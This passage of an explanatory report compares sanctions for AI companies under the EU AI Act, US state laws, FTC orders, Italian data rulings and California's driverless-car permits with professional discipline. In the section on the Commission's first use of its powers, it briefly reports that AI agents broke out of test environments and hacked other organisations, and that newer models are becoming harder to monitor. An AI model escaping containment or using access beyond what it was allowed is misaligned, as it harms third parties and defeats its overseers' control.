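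| Giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is whichever figure is lower. (The EU broadly defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million.) If a start-up with a turnover of €2 million sells a chatbot and breaks the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, its maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €60,000. Under the rule for large companies, the limit would be €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum of €300 million for the same breach, also 3% of turnover.

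Companies between these two extremes can lose a much larger share. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend the lower limit to "small mid-caps". ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes these as companies that have outgrown the small category but have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. The extension does not cover banned practices.

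| Company | Banned practice | Most other duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, €2 million turnover | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large company, €200 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Large company, €10 billion | €700 million | €300 million | €100 million |

The maximum fine jumps as a company grows. For a banned practice, a medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million could pay at most €3.5 million. If it grows into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million, it could pay up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover. Regulators can avoid absurd results because fines must be proportionate, but the maximums give them little guidance.

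The Act has no table of suggested sanctions like the Texas engineering board's. Each member state writes its own penalty rules within the EU's limits, so the same breach can lead to different fines in different countries, according to the guide *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*. The rules may include warnings and non-monetary measures, but the Act does not require a country to issue a warning before a fine. Countries also decide how far to fine their own public bodies, so a public hospital could be fined for misusing AI in one country but not in another.

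### The ten factors in Article 99

Article 99 lists ten factors for regulators to consider when deciding whether to impose a fine for a breach and how large it should be. Some would be familiar to a lawyers' disciplinary board, such as the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, and any money the company made or saved.

The list includes "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement". Intent matters less here than in American law, because a careless company and a deliberate one face the same maximum fine. Article 99 does not explicitly require fault for a fine, but the EU's highest court read that requirement into similar wording in data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) and could well do the same here.

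Under Article 99, regulators consider how far the company cooperated to end the breach and limit its effects, and what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected. These factors cover both meanings of remediation, fixing the cause and helping the victims. Article 99 does not mention speed, whereas American lawyers get credit for remediation only if their effort is "timely". A regulator could still consider speed, since a breach that is fixed quickly is shorter and probably harms fewer people.

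Regulators also consider, as a separate factor, how they learned of the breach, and in particular whether the company told them. *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* lists four factors that a company can still influence after a breach: cooperation, self-reporting, reducing harm, and the technical and organisational measures it had in place. The last doesn't belong on the list, because a company can't change the safeguards it had before the breach.

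The factors regulators must weigh don't include apology or inexperience. The closest factor to inexperience is company size, since regulators look at turnover and market share and must consider whether a small company could survive the penalty. But size is a poor measure of inexperience, because a software company with 40 staff and 30 years of experience gets the lower limit, while a new AI team inside a large bank doesn't. The small-company rule still makes sense as a way to avoid bankrupting companies over minor breaches.

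The Act allows for beginners more directly through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the Act in a sandbox if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. As with supervised practice for new doctors, this leniency applies only under supervision. According to ACT, start-ups and other smaller companies have priority access to the EU-level sandbox that the amendments created.

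Article 99's list of factors also omits earlier breaches, although they are among the most common aggravating factors in professional discipline. The article tells regulators to check whether the company has already paid a fine for the same conduct, but that mainly protects it from paying twice. By contrast, the article on fines for the EU's own institutions includes "similar previous infringements", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. National regulators can still count a company's record, because their list includes "any other aggravating or mitigating factor".

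Two large companies might both run chatbots that fail to tell customers they are talking to a machine. At the first, a software update removes the notice. The company spots this after three weeks, restores the notice, informs the regulator and contacts the customers. The second removes the notice on purpose because sales go up without it, then denies having done so. The companies differ on nearly every factor in Article 99, and the second could also face a fine for misleading the regulator. But Article 99 assigns the factors no weights, so nobody can tell from the text whether the first company should pay 1% of the maximum, half of it or nothing. The same gap in the American Bar Association's standards led courts to treat similar lawyers differently.

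### A shorter list for general-purpose AI models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules itself through its AI Office. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

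The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", but the article does not list fault as a reason for a larger or smaller fine. In choosing the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the developer has made during an investigation or in an official code of practice. The article does not list cooperation, self-reporting, help for victims or the developer's size. Proportionality may let the Commission consider some of these anyway, but a developer deciding whether to report its own breach has no guarantee of credit for doing so.

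The rule that gives small companies the lower limit applies only to fines under Article 99. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million over a general-purpose model, but only up to €60,000 over a chatbot it built on someone else's model. The €15 million limit would rarely matter in practice, since even a €1.5 million fine would be hard to call proportionate.

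One company can come under both lists. The July amendments put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the AI Office uses the maximums and all ten factors in Article 99. If a company's chatbot causes harm, its help to victims is a listed factor when the breach concerns the chatbot, but not when it concerns the underlying model. This difference is hard to justify.

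### What the Commission can do before it fines

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). These powers increase roughly in severity, but the Commission does not have to use them in order.

The AI Office normally starts with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". If those aren't enough, it can formally request information or documents. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request can lead to a fine even if the model breaks no other rule. The first requests went to more than 30 developers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

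If the answers are inadequate, or if a powerful model may pose a risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Medical regulators have no comparable power, because they cannot quickly test a doctor's judgement thousands of times.

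The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These commitments are similar to the undertakings that British doctors agree to.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. This period restarts each time the Commission takes an investigative step, up to a limit of ten years.

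In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can act much faster. It can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the developer broke the rules. British medical tribunals can similarly suspend a doctor while the regulator investigates. The Commission's order applies only to the model, however, so the company can keep selling its other models.

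For the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot from a company that also built the model, the AI Office can inspect offices, copy records and seal rooms. It can also enforce its orders with a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. That is about €274 a day for the start-up and €1.37 million a day for the company with €10 billion in turnover. After about seven months, the larger company would owe more than the €300 million maximum for a single fine. Daily penalties suit a regulator that cannot suspend a licence, because the total grows until the company fixes the problem. The AI Office must also publish its decisions with the companies' names, so a company that settles through binding commitments cannot keep the matter private.

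### When the EU's rules apply

The July amendments also delayed many of the Act's rules. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), just before the rules on high-risk AI would have started to apply. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 99 and the duties of developers of general-purpose models |
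| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; duties to be open about the use of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images; the end of extra time for older systems to mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

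As a result, regulators cannot yet enforce much of Article 99. Most deployers' duties, for instance, are in the high-risk rules, so a company that misuses a recruitment tool cannot be fined for breaking them until December 2027. Even then, the rules will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. This exemption gives companies some reason to keep an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer.

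The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. That is a fair reason to excuse companies that could not have known exactly what to do, but the delay also excuses companies that made no effort to prepare.

The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

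A deployer breaks the ban only by intentionally using AI to make such material, so an accidental image does not count. A developer breaks it by selling a system intended for this, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. The stricter test for developers makes sense because they can build safeguards into the system for every user.

Because the law limits fines for small companies, a three-person company that earns €2 million a year from an app for undressing people in photographs can be fined at most €140,000, about 26 days' turnover. That would not deter such a company, so regulators would need to take the app off the market, and prosecutors might have to bring criminal charges. Enforcement also depends on national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European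 Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

### Texas's cure period and South Korea's grace period

A cure period is a fixed time in which a company can fix a breach and avoid the penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days. The state's attorney general must send a company written notice of the alleged violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in time, changes its internal policies to prevent another violation, and sends a written statement with documents showing what it did.

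If the company doesn't, a court can impose these penalties:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One the company could have cured | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| One that nobody could cure | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| One that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

The cure period gives repair far more weight than professional discipline does. A lawyer who promptly repays a client may get a lighter sanction, but a Texas company that fixes its system in time gets none and doesn't have to compensate anyone already harmed. It also has less reason to look for problems before a notice arrives, since it can fix them afterwards without penalty. The law partly offsets this with a separate defence for companies that find their own violations, for example by testing their systems or asking users for feedback.

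The Texas law's main bans on private companies cover AI that someone develops or deploys with a harmful purpose, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against people. A careless company usually breaks no rule. Violators get 60 days to stop, even though they meant to do harm. In the three professions, repair counts least when the wrongdoing is deliberate. It would make more sense to offer a cure period for careless breaches and withhold it for deliberate ones.

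A company that tells the attorney general it has fixed a violation and then breaks its word faces only the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as for a curable violation. By contrast, lawyers who lied to judges about their use of AI were suspended from practice for months.

The Texas law has one direct link to professional discipline. If a court finds that a state-licensed person or company has violated the law, the attorney general can recommend further action by the agency that issued the licence. The agency may then suspend or revoke the licence, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. This could affect licensed deployers such as clinics.

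South Korea has a grace period that covers every company at the same time and does not depend on any notice. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for breaches such as not telling users that they are dealing with generative AI or ignoring an order to correct a violation. When a law's duties are new to everyone, a grace period works as leniency for inexperience. But it does not help companies founded after it ends, which may be the least experienced.

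### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious safety incidents. It does not require permits, unlike California's separate rules for driverless cars. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face its civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

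The amount depends on "the severity of the violation", the only factor the law lists, and there is no cure period. A court might consider a developer's intent or efforts at repair as part of severity, but the law does not require this. Honesty matters only in the ban on misleading statements about risk, which excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

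New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers and takes effect in January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed earlier in 2025 would have allowed ten times as much. The increase for repeat violations resembles the Florida engineering board's, but the amounts are small for the companies involved. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would earn the $3 million maximum in about three hours. Under the EU's 3% limit, the same developer could owe $300 million.

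Small maximum penalties leave regulators little room to vary the penalty with the conduct. If the worst violation costs a company three hours' income, a discount for prompt repair or a full confession is worth little. The EU's maximums are large enough for such discounts to matter, and the factors regulators must weigh under Article 99 come closest to those in the professional schemes.

| Law | Intent | Inexperience | Repair | Apology |
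|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 99 | Listed factor | Not listed, but small companies have lower maximums | Listed: ending the breach and reducing harm | Not listed |
| EU, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | Intent or negligence needed for any fine | Not listed | Not listed, but commitments count | Not listed |
| Texas | Part of the definition of the main bans | Not listed | A fix within 60 days of notice prevents a lawsuit | Not listed |
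| California, SB 53 | Not listed, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | Not listed, but only large developers face penalties | Not listed | Not listed |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not listed | Not listed, but only large developers face penalties | Not listed | Not listed |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (text of the Act only) | Not listed | Not listed, but no company faces fines for at least the first year | Not listed, but obeying a correction order avoids the fine for ignoring it | Not listed |

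## How have regulators treated AI companies so far?

Most AI laws are so new that few companies have paid a penalty under them. Regulators have mostly relied on older laws against deceiving customers and mishandling personal data, which cover AI companies like any others. They have used these laws to impose bans, fines and orders to delete data, although some of the best-known sanctions did not last.

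### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead it obtains an order, often by agreement, and a company that breaks the order can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. There are thus two main levels of sanction, and a company normally has to offend twice to reach the second.

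From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed customers, searched them or called the police as a result. One of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person's photograph in over 130 stores across the country.

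Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. It paid no fine. The ban resembles the restriction on the Florida engineer who may not design fire protection systems until he passes an exam. But Rite Aid's ban ends on a fixed date, whether or not the company has learned anything. (It would still have to test any later system and shut it down if it could not control the risks.)

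The FTC did not have to prove intent, and its case was mostly about carelessness, such as failing to test the system's accuracy or train the staff who used it. Rite Aid got little credit for switching the system off more than three years before the order. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security. That should have brought a heavier penalty, but the company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the new order, which may be why it paid nothing. It closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban was still in force.

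The developer DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming without evidence that its product replaces a professional. The order does not depend on whether the company meant to mislead anyone or was sorry. A human lawyer who knowingly made false claims about their services could be suspended, but DoNotPay could keep selling the same product with more modest advertising.

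The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, went further but later collapsed. The FTC alleged that the tool's customer-review function invented details users had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. A December 2024 order barred Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews but required no payment. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the FTC was holding a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do.

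A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. It said the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and the order burdened AI innovation, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The dissenters had a reasonable point about the law, but Rytr did nothing to earn the reversal. Professional regulators normally consider what a practitioner has done since losing a licence before restoring it, whereas here only the FTC's leadership had changed.

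### State attorneys general

American state attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer protection laws. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over the AI models it used to decide who could borrow. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested the models for unfair effects, and that their use of the average default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had to write rules for its use of AI, test its models and report to the attorney general. This combination of a moderate payment and supervised correction is the closest American equivalent to probation for a lawyer.

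Attorneys general have also often used the mildest sanction, a warning. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025), 44 of them told AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". The letter followed a Reuters investigation of Meta's rules for its chatbots. It imposed nothing, but a company that has received such a letter will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

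A warning has more force when the sender controls something the company wants. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Both have special powers over nonprofits, and OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, needed them to accept its restructuring plans. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported later that month that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by what the company had done since a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. He said OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us", including its chief executive, Sam Altman (Insurance Journal, 2025).

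Bonta was giving credit for repair, much as a medical tribunal might, but a meeting with top executives is weak evidence of it. The conditions that followed were stronger. In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI agreed, among other terms, to a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. Their leverage came from OpenAI's unusual history as a charity rather than from any AI law, so they could not use it against most other developers.

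### Italy's blocks and fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against AI companies earlier than most regulators. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after it had explained its use of personal data more clearly, given people a way to object to that use and started asking users their age.

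In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to report a data breach and lacking proper age checks. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante said it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account in setting the fine, but not how much larger the fine would otherwise have been. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

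The Garante again imposed a block before a fine in the case of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 it blocked the app from using Italians' data, citing the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis for processing users' data, publishing an inadequate privacy policy and having no working age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model.

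OpenAI changed its product within a month of being blocked, while the fine came almost 20 months after that and was later overturned. A block is similar to an interim suspension of a doctor. The company has a strong reason to fix the problem quickly because it loses users every day. A block is also unfair in the same way, because a company that later wins its case cannot get back the weeks it was blocked.

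### Sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children and post them on the social network X. On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such material. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. The same month, regulators in Britain and the EU opened formal investigations under their online safety laws.

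xAI's first repair was to limit image-making on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature but left the abuse possible. It later said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The three Asian governments lifted their blocks within weeks, after assurances from the company. They acted on promises before anyone could know whether the safeguards worked, whereas a medical tribunal would normally want evidence of change before letting a suspended doctor return.

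The EU's new ban on nudification apps gives regulators a much clearer rule for the next case than they had for this one.

### The first use of the EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has used only the milder enforcement powers in the AI Act for general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of these models, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Some accounts date the requests to around 1 September, probably because reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared then.

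The requests covered safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave details in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, because they had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that these companies were based in the United States, Europe and Asia.

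For the copyright requests, at least, the Commission followed the order of a sanction ladder. It first asked informally, then sent formal requests to companies that had not complied. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too. This is a sensible way to handle missing paperwork, since most companies will presumably answer once a fine is a real possibility.

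In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Officials quoted in a news report carried by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. In professional discipline, self-reporting of this kind normally counts in the professional's favour.

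The Commission's tone hardened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests about the incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Candour requires telling the regulator everything it needs to know, as well as giving early notice.

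*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was pressing for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions about changes concern repair, although Article 101 does not list repair as a factor.

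*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026 or January 2027. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, and its case would be stronger for any model already on sale at the time of the incident. Another difficulty is that both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, although their duties under the Act had already applied for almost a year.

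In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check those claims.

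The second argument is more persuasive. A regulator should not impose harsher measures just because it can, and withdrawing a model would punish many users who had nothing to do with the incidents. But the Commission cannot tell from written replies whether a developer's new safeguards work. It can already order an evaluation of a model, which would test the safeguards directly and give it better evidence for deciding whether anything harsher is necessary.

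### What a fine cannot do to Character.AI

Most of these sanctions depend on the company having money and staying in business. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, shows what happens when those conditions aren't met. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and its value peaked at more than $1 billion. By 2026 it faced investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm.

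In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which it called "extraordinary steps", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2026 it added measures to direct users who mention self-harm towards help. But in a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that the company had earlier marketed the service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". A regulator applying the professional schemes would have had to weigh that alleged knowledge against the later safety measures.

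The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, before the states could finish their cases. American bankruptcy law lets states keep suing to enforce their consumer and safety laws, but if they win, they have to claim the money alongside the other creditors. In a liquidation, a fine meant as punishment normally comes after compensation and ordinary debts. This is fair to the creditors, since a large fine would otherwise take money from people the company had harmed, including bereaved families. It also means that a fine would barely affect the people who ran the company. A buyer can usually take a bankrupt business free of old claims, so the new owner might not pay either.

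The states focused on Character.ai's most sensitive asset, its users' conversations. On 14 October they told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's 48-page standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set.

On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject Character.AI's planned auction of user data. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The data included sexual conversations, confessions to "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The only bidder disclosed at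 that point, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. The investment firm Octave Advisors turned out to be behind it.

The attorneys general objected that nothing in the contract would require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that they asked the court to reject the terms and the bidder, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and attach conditions to protect users. They cited the company's promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but bankruptcy law gives customer data special protection only if a company has promised not to transfer it at all. According to Bot Mutiny, Character.AI's policy allowed transfers.

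The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder the same day, but the states seem to have won protection for children's data. The sale excludes that data, as HWSW's *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI* points out, but includes adults' conversations. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), named Smirks and Pangs as the winner on 2 December, with a bid of over $32 million, $24.7 million of it in cash. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the deals go through (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

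Clients of a failed law firm are better protected than Character.AI's users. A court can appoint another lawyer to take charge of the files, and the duty of confidentiality continues after the firm closes. People told Character.AI's "therapist" and "physician" characters things they might otherwise have told a professional, but no comparable duty protected what they wrote. The states had to ask a bankruptcy judge to create that protection in about six weeks, while other creditors wanted the highest price.

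### Which rungs regulators use

The table sets these cases against the sanction ladder for professionals.

| Rung | Closest equivalent for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Warning | The 44 attorneys general's letter; Bonta's letter to xAI |
| Reprimand | A public FTC order with no payment, such as Rytr's (since set aside) |
| Fine or payment | DoNotPay, Earnest, Luka; OpenAI in Italy (annulled) |
| Conditions | Earnest's testing and reports; the terms of OpenAI's restructuring |
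| Suspension | Italy's block on ChatGPT; three countries' blocks on Grok; Rite Aid's five-year ban on one technology |
| Loss of licence | None |

Regulators have used most levels of sanction, but no single regulator has used them all. The FTC can impose long bans but can seldom fine a company for a first violation. Italy's Garante can impose fines and block services, but only in cases involving personal data. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models come closest to covering the full range, but so far it has only asked questions. A company may therefore receive a fine or a ban depending on which regulator acts first, much as the penalty for a hallucinated citation depends on the judge.

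Regulators could not impose the most severe sanction, revoking a licence, because these companies had none. Rite Aid and Character.AI both stopped or sold their business because they ran out of money, and regulators had no say in the timing. None of the sanctions barred an executive from running another AI company, whereas Missouri's engineering board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan as well as their firm's certificate.

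Regulators also rarely explain how a company's conduct changed the penalty. The Garante mentioned OpenAI's cooperation without saying how much it affected the penalty, and Bonta praised the company's response in an interview. None of the sanctions here depended on inexperience or an apology. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early, and how it treats them will be the first good evidence of whether early disclosure benefits an AI developer.

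## How does California discipline driverless car operators?

Operators of driverless cars in California need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict, suspend or revoke it. Few other companies that deploy AI hold a licence that a regulator can take away. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo builds the driving system and also runs the taxis, so it is both a developer and a deployer.

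### Earning the permit

A company moves up through three permits. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distances under rules adopted on 28 April 2026.

| Permit | What it allows | Miles needed first, ordinary cars | Miles needed first, heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests with a trained person at the wheel | None on public roads | None on public roads |
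| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel and no paying passengers | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Commercial deployment | Driverless service to the public | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

The miles have to cover the conditions the company wants to operate in, so a car that has only driven on dry suburban streets does not qualify for freeways. A company that wants to charge for rides also has to meet the California Public Utilities Commission's rules for robotaxis.

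These distances are short. A hundred test cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days. Road crashes kill roughly one American for every 80 million miles driven, so a car could complete both stages without a serious crash and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

The DMV therefore also requires a safety case at every stage, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must explain, among other things, how remote staff help a car that gets stuck and how it investigates crashes. It must also give examples of safety incidents it detected and how it responded, which is the closest the scheme comes to requiring what medical tribunals call insight. The law firm Covington points out that the federal road safety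 regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has only ever encouraged companies to submit safety assessments. NHTSA does not approve them, and most have been general descriptions. By contrast, the DMV evaluates the safety case and can bring in outside experts.

A company also needs new approval to extend its permit to another type of road, a new area or different hours, or to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For ordinary cars, each application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

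### From police notice to revocation

The California DMV can also restrict a permit in steps. Before April 2026, its deployment rules listed only suspension and revocation. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now allows "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not warrant suspension or revocation.

| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer records a traffic violation, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV |
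| Restriction | The DMV limits the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the hours, the speed or the weather, or requires a person in the car |
| Suspension | The company must stop deploying the affected cars |
| Revocation | The company loses the permit |

Police have been able to issue notices since 1 July 2026. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car put someone at risk. A notice carries no fine. Wheelfront, a motoring site, calls the change a partial correction after years in which driverless cars broke traffic laws without consequences.

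A fine of a few hundred dollars would not deter Waymo, though critics who wanted ordinary traffic tickets have a point about fairness, since a human driver who runs a red light has to pay. The notices are more useful as evidence, because the DMV learns from them about violations that caused no crash. The DMV can then ask what went wrong and what the company has done to prevent a repeat, and it can suspend the permit if the company fails to answer.

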